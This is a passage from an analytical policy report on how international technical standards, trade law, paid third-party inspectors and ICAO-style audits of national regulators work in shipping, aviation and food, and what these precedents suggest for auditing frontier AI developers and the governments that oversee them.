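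Suppose a country required every imported surgical robot to pass its own test of the AI inside, although ISO and the IEC had published a different one. The exporting country could complain, and the importer would have to use the international test as a basis for its own unless that test was ineffective or inappropriate. If a country adopted the international test to protect safety, its rule would be presumed under Article 2.5 not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

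ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside a company, is a poor fit for the TBT Agreement, which defines technical regulations as rules about a product's characteristics or the processes and production methods related to them. A requirement for a company to have a risk committee is hard to describe as either.

Even a good product standard would help with only part of the problem. Trade law would discourage a country from demanding much more than the standard, but it would not make a country without AI rules adopt any, and the main worry about frontier AI is that some countries will regulate too little.

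### AI sold as a service

Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, which looks more like buying a service than importing a product. The TBT agreement doesn't cover services. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) does, but its counterpart to Article 2.4 is weak. It requires judges to take account of international standards when they assess certain licensing and technical rules. Many GATS duties also apply only to the sectors each country chose to open, in lists that mostly date from the 1990s and don't mention AI models.

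A model inside a car would fall under the rules for goods, while the same model on a website would probably fall under the rules for services (GATS). It is unclear which rules would cover a model that a customer downloads. An ISO/IEC standard could have significant legal weight for the car and very little for the website, even if the website posed the greater danger.

### Import bans on AI from uncertified states

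Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from countries that an international body has not certified. In an appendix, they argue that such bans are lawful on the face of it. They concede that whether trade law applies to AI is debatable, but assume it does, partly because the Appellate Body has applied old commitments to new technologies. That assumption is reasonable, but the rest of the argument is too optimistic.

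The proposal relies first on the exceptions in GATS and in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, for measures necessary to protect life or health. WTO judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. The aim would surely be important enough, and a ban on direct access to a dangerous model could contribute to it. But the proposal would also ban a chair designed with an uncertified model. The chair is no more dangerous than any other, so banning it protects people only by putting pressure on the country the model came from. Testing the model or licensing its developer would be an obvious milder alternative, although today's tests may not be reliable enough.

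The United States once banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the way the ban was applied, partly because it kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. A ban on all AI from an uncertified country would likewise shut out careful developers there. The United States won a later ruling after it agreed to accept foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness and made serious efforts to negotiate a treaty. An AI ban would therefore be legally safer if individual developers could qualify on their own. Certification by an international body would also help, because one country would not be imposing its own rules on the rest.

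Trager and colleagues also cite the security exceptions, which cover action a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". GATT limits this broad wording to particular situations, such as trade in arms and "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges can check whether such an emergency exists, but the United States maintains that each country decides for itself. A permanent ban for ordinary safety reasons would be hard to fit into these exceptions, though a ban that carried out a binding decision of the UN Security Council would be much easier to justify.

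Their point about international standards is better. They note that the TBT agreement favours measures based on such standards, which their proposed body could write. But they also suggest that a small group of states might start the scheme, and after the dolphin case, a closed group's standards would not count as international. The founders could avoid this problem by letting any WTO member join on the same terms from the first day, even if only a few did.

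A narrow ban on access to untested models, with a way for foreign developers to qualify, would probably survive a WTO challenge, but a ban on everything produced with any use of uncertified AI probably would not. While the Appellate Body has no judges, a large country could keep even the broad ban by appealing a ruling against it. Its trading partners could respond with tariffs, with or without the WTO's permission, and a government considering such a ban should probably worry more about that retaliation than about a panel ruling.

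## How standards enter national law and who inspects

International standards are addressed to governments, so each country has to put them into its own law before they bind an airline or a shipowner. Someone then has to check whether the firm complies, and in shipping and aviation the firm often pays the inspector.

### Four routes into national law

The United States usually rewrites international standards as its own regulations, which can take years. Many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound and record over the rest. By 2022, an ICAO Standard and a matching EU rule required 25 hours on large new airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, proposed the same change in late 2023, and Congress ordered it in 2024. Section 121.359 of the federal aviation regulations still required only two hours when a panel blew out of a Boeing 737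 over Oregon in January 2024. Nobody stopped the recorder in time after landing, so investigators lost the sound from the flight.

The delay allows time for scrutiny. The FAA has to publish a draft, estimate its costs, invite comments from anyone and answer the important ones, and a court can overturn a rule if the agency skips these steps. Pilots who worry about who might listen to 25 hours of their conversation can raise their concerns before the rule binds their employers. American agencies can also cite an outside text instead of rewriting it, but federal rules limit the citation to one edition, so the agency has to decide again whether to adopt each new edition.

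Section 306A of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, which Parliament added in 2015, lets ministers write regulations that refer to a treaty as amended from time to time. The 2020 regulations on life-saving appliances do this for the SOLAS chapter on lifeboats. When IMO's members amend that chapter and too few object to block the change, British law changes on the day the amendment takes effect, without a vote in Parliament. Ministers decide whether the government objects at IMO before the deadline. Britain had good reason to want a faster route, because it had taken years to enact treaty amendments it had already accepted at IMO.

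An EU regulation becomes law in every member state without any action by national parliaments. The EU used one, Regulation 725/2004, to apply IMO's port security code, which took effect in July 2004. Article 3 also made some of the code's Part B compulsory in the EU, although IMO had adopted Part B as guidance. The European Parliament and the member governments could examine the text, but national parliaments could not reject or adapt it.

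Some food laws adopt Codex limits by default. New Zealand, for example, accepts imported food if its residues are within either the country's own limit or the Codex one. This means a small country can do much less toxicology itself. But it also has to accept calculations based on an average diet, which China objected to in the case of ractopamine and offal. And it may be accepting limits that Codex adopted by a margin of two votes.

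| Route | Example | Speed | Scrutiny at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the text | US rule on voice recorders | Can run years behind ICAO | Public comment on each change, and review by courts |
| Refer to the treaty as amended | British lifeboat regulations of 2020 | Immediate | Parliament approves the reference once, and not the later changes |
| EU regulation | Regulation 725/2004 on port security | One decision for all member states | European Parliament and governments, but not national parliaments |
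| Codex limit by default | New Zealand's rule on imported food | Little or no delay | Little, beyond the country's own part in Codex |

The automatic routes into national law are safest for a country whose officials read the drafts and argue about them at the international body, as Britain's do at IMO. A country that adopts the same texts without sending anyone to the meetings also gets rules into law quickly, but without anyone having examined them on its behalf.

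### States that fall behind

About a third of ICAO's members struggle to set up full procedures for updating their aviation law in time, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024. Some procedures give too little detail on how to handle the letters in which ICAO announces changes. Others lack realistic deadlines or don't involve both lawyers and engineers. Many governments also have too few qualified people to write the rules. Inspectors can hardly penalise an airline for breaking a rule their country hasn't enacted, and ICAO concludes that the legal basis for inspectors' work in these countries is either incomplete or out of line with the latest standards.

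Copying another country's regulations helps at first. ICAO saw improvement among states that had done so, but 35 per cent of them had no full process for updating the copied rules when the Annexes changed. Updating is a bigger problem for airworthiness rules, as about half of all states have deficient procedures for amending them.

Over 60 per cent of audited states now have an effective system for identifying differences between their rules and ICAO standards and notifying ICAO of them, more than double the share given in ICAO's older manual. However, 80 per cent of states still have difficulty identifying the significant differences and publishing them in the national manual that foreign pilots consult.

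### The shipowner pays the surveyor

Classification societies began as a service to insurers. Underwriters who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London set up a register in 1760 that graded ships' hulls and equipment, so they could judge the risk of insuring a ship without seeing it.

A classification society now does two jobs on the same ship. It checks the hull and machinery against its own technical rules, and an owner whose ship fails will struggle to get insurance. It also surveys the ship for the flag state and issues the SOLAS certificates in that state's name. Liberia, for example, could not easily keep surveyors in every large port, but the big societies already have them there. SOLAS allows this delegation but requires the flag state to "fully guarantee" that the inspection is complete and efficient.

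The owner chooses the society and pays for both jobs. An owner who doesn't want to replace corroded steel can look for a society that will require less replacement, and the societies know this. The problem became notorious because of two old tankers.

The Erika, built in 1975 and registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Corrosion had weakened the hull. The Italian society RINA had confirmed the ship's class certificate the month before the spill. In November 2002 the Prestige, built in 1976 and registered in the Bahamas, sank off north-west Spain and spilled about 60,000 tonnes. The American Bureau of Shipping had surveyed it in Dubai that May.

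The two societies fared differently in court. French judges convicted RINA and Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, of a pollution offence, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. RINA had claimed a state's immunity because it issued certificates for Malta, but the court held that it had given this up by the way it defended the case. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping in New York for about a billion dollars and lost its appeal, also in 2012, because it could not show that the society had been reckless. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice made immunity harder to claim, in a case about a ferry that sank in the Red Sea, killing about a thousand people. It allowed the victims' relatives to sue RINA in Italy as long as the society had not been exercising a state's sovereign powers.

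The EU tightened its rules on the societies in 2001 and again in 2009. A society now needs recognition from the European Commission before it can work for an EU flag state. The Commission reassesses each society at least every two years, using inspectors from an agency that the EU created after the Erika sank, and can fine it or withdraw recognition. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a society, and no single company may provide a substantial part of its income. When an owner changes societies, the old one must hand its records to the new one so that demands for repairs aren't lost.

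Under the EU rules, if a court also orders a flag state to pay for an accident caused by a classification society's negligence, the state can recover the money from the society. The state may cap the amount, but at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for damaged property. These sums are small compared with the cost of an oil spill. A society has more to lose if the Commission withdraws its recognition, or if port inspectors keep detaining ships it has passed.

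The EU left shipowners paying the surveyors who inspect their ships, but it tried to make those surveyors more afraid of someone other than the owners.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the FAA delegates inspection to people even closer to the firm. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who review designs and approve them on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

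The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA engineers never received a full account of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

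The FAA invited a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions to review the certification. The panel reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. It also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA. In September 2020, the transport committee of the House of Representatives blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, and called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient. The committee published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the staff who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

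A committee appointed by the transport secretary had reached a milder view that January, finding delegation sound in principle and recommending improvements. The findings don't really conflict. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA would need a far larger staff to replace them. But delegation only works if the regulator knows enough to choose what to check itself, and the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to do that.

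The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each new member of a large manufacturer's unit, and managers may not interfere with the members' work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate some decisions on critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

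Pressure on unit members continued after the reform. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities to retaliate against them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations over the previous two years. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had still found the fault, which is some evidence that the system works.

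Later that month, the FAA again let Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. It had withdrawn that power in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. The authorisation for Boeing's unit never lapsed, and the FAA renewed it for three years from June 2025, so Boeing employees continued to act for the regulator in 2026.

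Boeing bore most of the financial consequences. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Relatives of the dead could also sue Boeing. The FAA is much better protected because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that people generally can't sue the government over how it chooses to check aircraft designs.

Other regulators also struggle to supervise their delegates. ICAO reminds states that they remain responsible for whatever they delegate, yet a little under half of them lack a full process for supervising delegated airworthiness tasks. Most states lack an effective system for supervising the examiners who give pilots their practical tests. This is partly because industry pays better, and about 45 per cent of states don't make sure that their authorities can attract and keep enough qualified staff.

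### Illinois and California

An Illinois law could make international standards binding on some frontier AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and say how it approaches international standards. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own plan, so a developer that wrote an ISO standard into its plan would be legally bound to follow it, though it could also leave the standard out.

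From 2028 these developers must also hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Act, the developer pays, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any serious lapses and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

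Illinois appears to be the first state to require a yearly audit, though sources differ on what other states require. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in New York or California.

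TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the Act makes private firms reach highly subjective conclusions, WTOP News reports. The objection is partly right. A ship surveyor can measure the thickness of a steel plate and compare it with a number in a rule, but an AI auditor has no such number. However, the auditor only has to check whether the company wrote a plan covering the required subjects and followed it, and financial auditors make similar judgements about internal controls every year. The more serious problem, which is common to process standards, is that a developer can follow a weak plan faithfully and pass.

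California has regulated AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. Under AB 1405, signed in September 2026, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must be registered with a state agency from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the law's independence rules, such as bans on auditors reviewing their own earlier work or assigning someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. The agency can remove auditors that break the rules from the register. California does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

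A second law, SB 813, lets auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks apply for a higher status, independent verification organisation. The agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria. BSA, a software industry association, opposed the bill as premature and argued that it did too little to ensure that state-approved verifiers would be competent. Whether BSA was right will depend largely on the agency's criteria.

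In March 2025 the bill would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May it offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The change was wise, because immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier, as some shipowners did.

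California may yet make verification compulsory. On 18 November 2026, the governor released recommendations that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to pass most of these measures.

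### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*: safeguards and monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team to check that these work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure faults are fixed.

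Under the accord, the government neither appoints an auditor nor prescribes a testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditor reports to the board's committee, whereas an Illinois auditor's findings reach the public in redacted form. A board can act quickly on bad findings, but it answers to shareholders who may want the model released. The accord does leave room for binding rules, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

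Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer for long periods, whereas a visiting auditor sees mainly what the company has prepared. In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Six days later, California's governor asked experts to consider requiring each frontier laboratory to have a state-approved organisation on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

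On-site oversight suits AI well because developers make important decisions during training and internal use, before there is a finished product to certify. But Boeing's case shows that being on site isn't enough. Its unit members worked in the building and understood the aircraft, and some still felt pressure from managers who controlled their careers. An outside evaluator has a different employer, which helps, but may still depend on the developer for access and future work. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become awkward, unless a law or contract prevents it.

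### Who pays, who accredits and who is liable

| Inspector | Who pays | Who approves the inspector | Who answers for a bad inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification society, EU flag | Shipowner | Flag state, from a list the Commission recognises | Flag state; courts may also hold the society liable |
| Boeing's authorised staff | Boeing | FAA | Mainly Boeing |
| Auditor in Illinois | Developer | No public body; the Act sets a test of competence | The Act's fines fall only on the developer |
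| Registered auditor in California | Normally the company that orders the audit | State agency | The auditor can lose its registration |
| Auditor under the accord | Presumably the company | The company | Nobody, under the accord itself |

Shipping and aviation let the inspected firm pay its inspector, so payment alone can't disqualify an AI auditor. Payment by the firm does more damage when the firm also picks the auditor and nobody checks the result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors passed far fewer factories that were over the limit, and the factories then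 cut their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

Illinois could copy the fund easily. The Act already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it, so the same levy could pay auditors assigned by the state. Accreditation would take more work, because Illinois has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to withdraw recognition from a classification society. A developer can rehire an auditor the next year even if it missed something obvious. The state could require auditors to be on California's register, once that exists.

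Liability is the least developed part. The Illinois fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford, and only the attorney general can seek them. The Act doesn't penalize careless auditors or give victims a right to sue, although victims keep any claims they have under other laws. Few firms can audit a frontier model, however, and unlimited liability might drive them out. The EU's approach to ship surveyors would be a reasonable place to start. It sets a minimum sum that the state can recover, and surveyors risk losing their recognition.

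Repeating the measurements would be the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney. To check an AI developer's safety tests, a state would need its own staff to rerun a sample of them on the same version of the model, and the developer would have to keep that version available.

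## How national regulators are themselves audited

Countries accept each other's aircraft certificates on the assumption that a competent authority issued them. In 1995 some of ICAO's members complained that nobody was checking this. ICAO now audits nearly every national aviation authority and publishes the scores. IMO also audits governments but publishes much less, and Codex has no audits.

### From volunteers to compulsory audits

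ICAO began by assessing states that volunteered. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* describes 67 assessments over two years, covering only crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. Each state saw only its own results. The combined results confirmed that weak oversight was a worldwide problem, and in 1997 a conference of the heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits. If ICAO audited every state and paid for the audits from its regular budget, all states would face the same questions.

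ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) began on 1 January 1999. Every state had to sign the same memorandum accepting the audits, and none could change its terms. In 2005 ICAO widened the programme to all the Annexes that contain safety rules. ICAO reports that by January 2025 the programme had audited 187 of ICAO's 193 member states. The six it had not audited included Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen.

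ICAO widened access to its audit results in stages. In 1999 other governments could read only a summary of each audit, on a secure website. ICAO could also publish the report on a state that failed to act on its recommendations, according to FlightGlobal's *The 1990s milestones in the new industry safety standards system include*. The public first saw excerpts in 2006, and according to Flight Safety Foundation (2007), ICAO had to release summaries from 23 March 2008. Today anyone can compare countries' scores by subject on ICAO's *USOAP Results*. ICAO claims, plausibly but without giving figures, that states fixed problems faster as the results became more public.

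### What the auditors ask

ICAO's auditors examine the government authority, not the airlines, and look for eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. The scores in this table are global averages from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Critical element | What a state needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
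| 2. Regulations | Detailed national rules in line with the Annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | Authorities with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Technical staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training for inspectors | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Procedures, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a person or firm may start work | 69.4 | 74.0 |
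| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspection of licence and certificate holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A way to get faults fixed on time, with penalties if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five elements concern what a state has set up, and the last three whether it uses it.

The auditors work from a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the 2020 edition. Each question belongs to one element and to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or aerodromes. The state has to prove that it complies, so if the auditors can't get enough evidence, ICAO issues a finding and marks the question "not satisfactory". The state then draws up a corrective action plan, and ICAO closes the finding only after verifying that the state has dealt with every deficiency in it. Verification may take another visit, but ICAO can often check laws and written procedures from Montreal.

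ICAO raises a "significant safety concern" when a state lets a certificate holder, such as an airline, keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO sends the details to all member governments, and some may then restrict the state's airlines, as happened to Thailand in 2015. The concern is about the state's oversight, and ICAO stresses that it doesn't necessarily mean a particular airline is unsafe. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025) records one new concern that year.

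### How the score works

ICAO sums up an audit in a percentage called effective implementation (EI):

EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Suppose an invented country, Maravia, doesn't design or build aircraft, and ICAO sets aside 150 of the 790 questions as not applicable. If the auditors are satisfied on 416 of the remaining 640, Maravia scores 65 per cent. It satisfies 308 of the 400 questions on elements 1 to 5 (77 per cent), but only 108 of the 240 on elements 6 to 8 (45 per cent).

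Maravia then passes better regulations and writes new manuals. ICAO reads them and closes 32 findings, which raises the score to 448 ÷ 640, or 70 per cent, although Maravia's inspectors have not visited any more airlines. The formula weights every question equally, so a manual can count for as much as an inspection programme. ICAO partly compensates by calculating separate scores for elements 6 to 8 and for "priority" questions, which matter most for operational safety.

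### What the scores show

The average score among the 159 states that ICAO has visited or reviewed under its current method rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024. ICAO put the worldwide average for 2025 at 69 per cent when it released its safety report in July 2026. According to ICAO, 86 states have reached 75 per cent or more.

Real countries have improved much as Maravia did. Average scores on elements 1 to 5 rose by 9.6 points over the decade, and those on elements 6 to 8 by less than 4. The contrast is greatest in western and central Africa, where states average 82.6 per cent on legislation, almost as high as Europe, but 35.7 per cent on resolving safety issues, about half of Europe's figure. A country can copy a good law in a year, but to enforce it, the country has to keep paying inspectors and be willing to penalise its own airlines. About 40 per cent of states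 have not set up procedures for graduated penalties, such as fines or suspensions, against airlines that leave faults uncorrected.

Some authorities also seem to tailor their documents to the audit. ICAO found that states often wrote their inspectors' manuals for air traffic services to mirror its audit questions, without making clear what an inspector should verify or how.

States score highest on airworthiness, at 82.5 per cent, and lowest on accident investigation, at 56.1 per cent. Many lack an independent and properly funded accident investigator.

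A published score may also be old. In the audit cycle that ended in 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year. In 2025 it carried out 15, along with six validation missions to check on corrections. At 15 a year, auditing all 193 members would take almost 13 years, and the inspectors who earned a country a good score could have left long before the next visit. ICAO chooses whom to audit partly by risk, so some countries wait longer than others. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the programme this year, says in ICAO's *Insight* (2026) that he sees a clear need to explore time limits on old results, but ICAO has not made a decision.

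ICAO's audit programme depends on governments to lend it experts, and had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024. Its workload isn't shrinking, as ICAO made 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985.

### Whether the audits made flying safer

ICAO's evidence that its audit programme works is not strong. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states over ten years. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. The average change across all the repeat audits was a gain of 4.94 points, which ICAO takes as a sign that the programme works. But 44 per cent of the repeat audits ended in a lower score, and swings of 15 or 20 points are large for government departments. Some of the movement may come from changes in the questions or the audit teams, and some of the falls may be real declines that the earlier audit did not prevent.

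The other evidence compares fatal accidents with a projection. ICAO took the lowest yearly rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999 and applied it to actual traffic. Fatal accidents fell after 1999, while the projection grew with traffic. Using the lowest earlier rate is more cautious than using the average, but the projection still assumes that flying would have become no safer after 1999 without the audits. That is unlikely, since airlines were, for instance, fitting better systems to warn pilots of high ground during the same years. ICAO lists improved technology and other oversight measures among the causes of the decline.

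A better study would compare later accident rates in states that ICAO audited early with those in similar states that it audited late. Even then, fatal accidents may be too rare to give an answer. Scheduled flights by larger aeroplanes had ten fatal accidents worldwide in 2024 and four in 2025, and a single crash accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025, so these figures are little help in judging individual states' regulators.

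The case for the audits is stronger when it rests on changes in the authorities themselves. In eastern and southern Africa, the score for qualified staff rose from 31 to 60 per cent in ten years. ICAO raises a score only after checking the evidence, so the rise probably reflects real training and recruitment, although money and help from outside may have contributed as much as the audits.

### Shipping and food

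IMO also began with voluntary audits, in the mid-2000s, and made them compulsory in January 2016 by amending SOLAS and other treaties through tacit acceptance. The audits cover the main treaties on safety, pollution and crew training. Auditors from other member states examine a government's work as a flag state, a port state and a coastal state, which has duties such as search and rescue. IMO planned to audit every member once every seven years, but the pandemic disrupted the schedule.

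| | ICAO | IMO |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory since | 1999 | 2016 |
| Scope | Eight elements of oversight, across all the safety Annexes | Duties of flag, port and coastal states under the main treaties |
| Result | Findings and a percentage score | Findings and observations, without a score |
| What the public can see | Each state's scores by subject | Mostly what the state agrees to release |

IMO circulates summaries of its audit findings without naming the states. Recurring problems include governments failing to turn treaties into national law and supervising classification societies weakly. ICAO finds much the same problems in aviation. Anonymous summaries help governments learn from each other's mistakes, but they are of little use to a cargo owner who wants to know whether a ship's flag state does its job, and they put less pressure on a government that does it badly. Member states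 with large ship registries have reason to prefer anonymity.

Codex doesn't audit national food authorities. FAO and WHO publish a tool that countries can voluntarily use to assess their own systems. Importing governments therefore send their own inspectors. A country that exports beef to both the United States and the European Union has to satisfy auditors from each, who apply different laws and may ask for different changes. A country that exports little food may never have an outside audit, however poor its controls, and the people at risk are its own consumers. A universal audit like ICAO's would cover such countries too.

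### Nobody audits AI regulators

No international body examines how well a government oversees AI developers. The nearest thing is a network of government AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union, but China did not join.

The members have worked mainly on testing models together, which is useful preparation for common standards. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, they ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models to see how much differences in method changed the results. In the second, they compared how models behaved in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. In the third, in 2025, they tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity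 weaknesses.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed the word "safety" from their own institutes' names. The new name is accurate, because the network measures models and has never inspected a regulator. Most of its members are not regulators. The British and American institutes test models with the developers' agreement and can't order a company to do anything, whereas the European Commission's AI Office can.

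### The eight elements applied to AI

An auditor could put some of ICAO's questions to an AI regulator now.

| Critical element | Question for an AI regulator | Whether an auditor could answer it today |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | Can officials demand documents and access to a model? | Yes, by reading the law |
| 2. Regulations | Are there detailed rules on testing and incident reports? | Partly, as there is no international text to compare them with |
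| 3. State system | Does an authority have clear duties, a budget and rules on conflicts of interest? | Yes |
| 4. Technical staff | Are the evaluators qualified? | Only by counting staff and training, as nobody has agreed on qualifications |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Do they have written procedures, secure premises and enough computing power? | Mostly |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Must a model meet requirements before release? | Rarely, because few countries require approval |
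| 7. Surveillance | Does the authority check developers regularly? | Only where the law gives it that job |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Does it get faults fixed, and penalise developers that refuse? | Not yet, as the EU's enforcement powers date only from August 2026 |

Auditing an AI regulator doesn't require a reliable test of whether a model is safe. ICAO's auditors don't test aircraft, and an AI auditor wouldn't need to run a model to find out that a regulator has no budget. Audits could therefore start before experts agree on technical limits.

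Copying ICAO's formula would cause a problem with element 6. ICAO leaves out questions that don't apply to a state, which is fair to a country without an aircraft factory. But if an AI auditor treated approval before release as "not applicable" wherever the law doesn't require it, a government could avoid those questions, and perhaps raise its percentage, by never passing such a law. The members would have to decide beforehand which powers every country with frontier developers must have, and count any missing power as a failure.

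An early AI audit would also rely heavily on elements 1 to 5, where aviation regulators have found it easiest to improve. ICAO has had to teach its own auditors to tell a process that exists on paper from one that people use. This was part of the training it gave more than 110 auditors before adding new questions on safety management in August 2026. AI auditors could check for the same difference by asking to see the last five incident reports a regulator received and what it did about each one. Governments might resist, because those files would contain developers' secrets.

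Most countries would struggle to hire enough evaluators, since few governments can compete with AI companies for them. In aviation, small states can share inspectors through regional organisations. In 2024 ICAO completed its first assessment of such an organisation, in East Africa, under a revised voluntary scheme. Auditors of AI regulators could likewise accept a shared team of evaluators, provided each government kept enough expertise to understand the team's findings and act on them.

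The members of the AI network could begin by assessing each other voluntarily, as ICAO's members did. ICAO moved from voluntary to compulsory audits in about four years and IMO took roughly ten, but both already had treaties that set out what governments owed each other. The AI network has no such treaty, so its members would first have to write down the duties they want to audit.

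## How access to markets and ports enforces the standards

ICAO can publish a poor audit score but can't make a government improve. The Chicago Convention's penalties for states and airlines have had little practical effect. A government is more likely to fix its aviation authority or ship register because a richer country may turn away its aircraft or ships.

### ICAO's own penalties

Under Article 84 of the Convention, a state can ask ICAO's Council to decide a dispute that negotiation has failed to settle. The parties can't vote on it, and the loser has 60 days to appeal, normally to the International Court of Justice. If a state defies the outcome, Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend its voting power. Article 87 bans an airline that defies a ruling. Both penalties depend on a final ruling in a dispute, so failing an audit alone doesn't trigger either.

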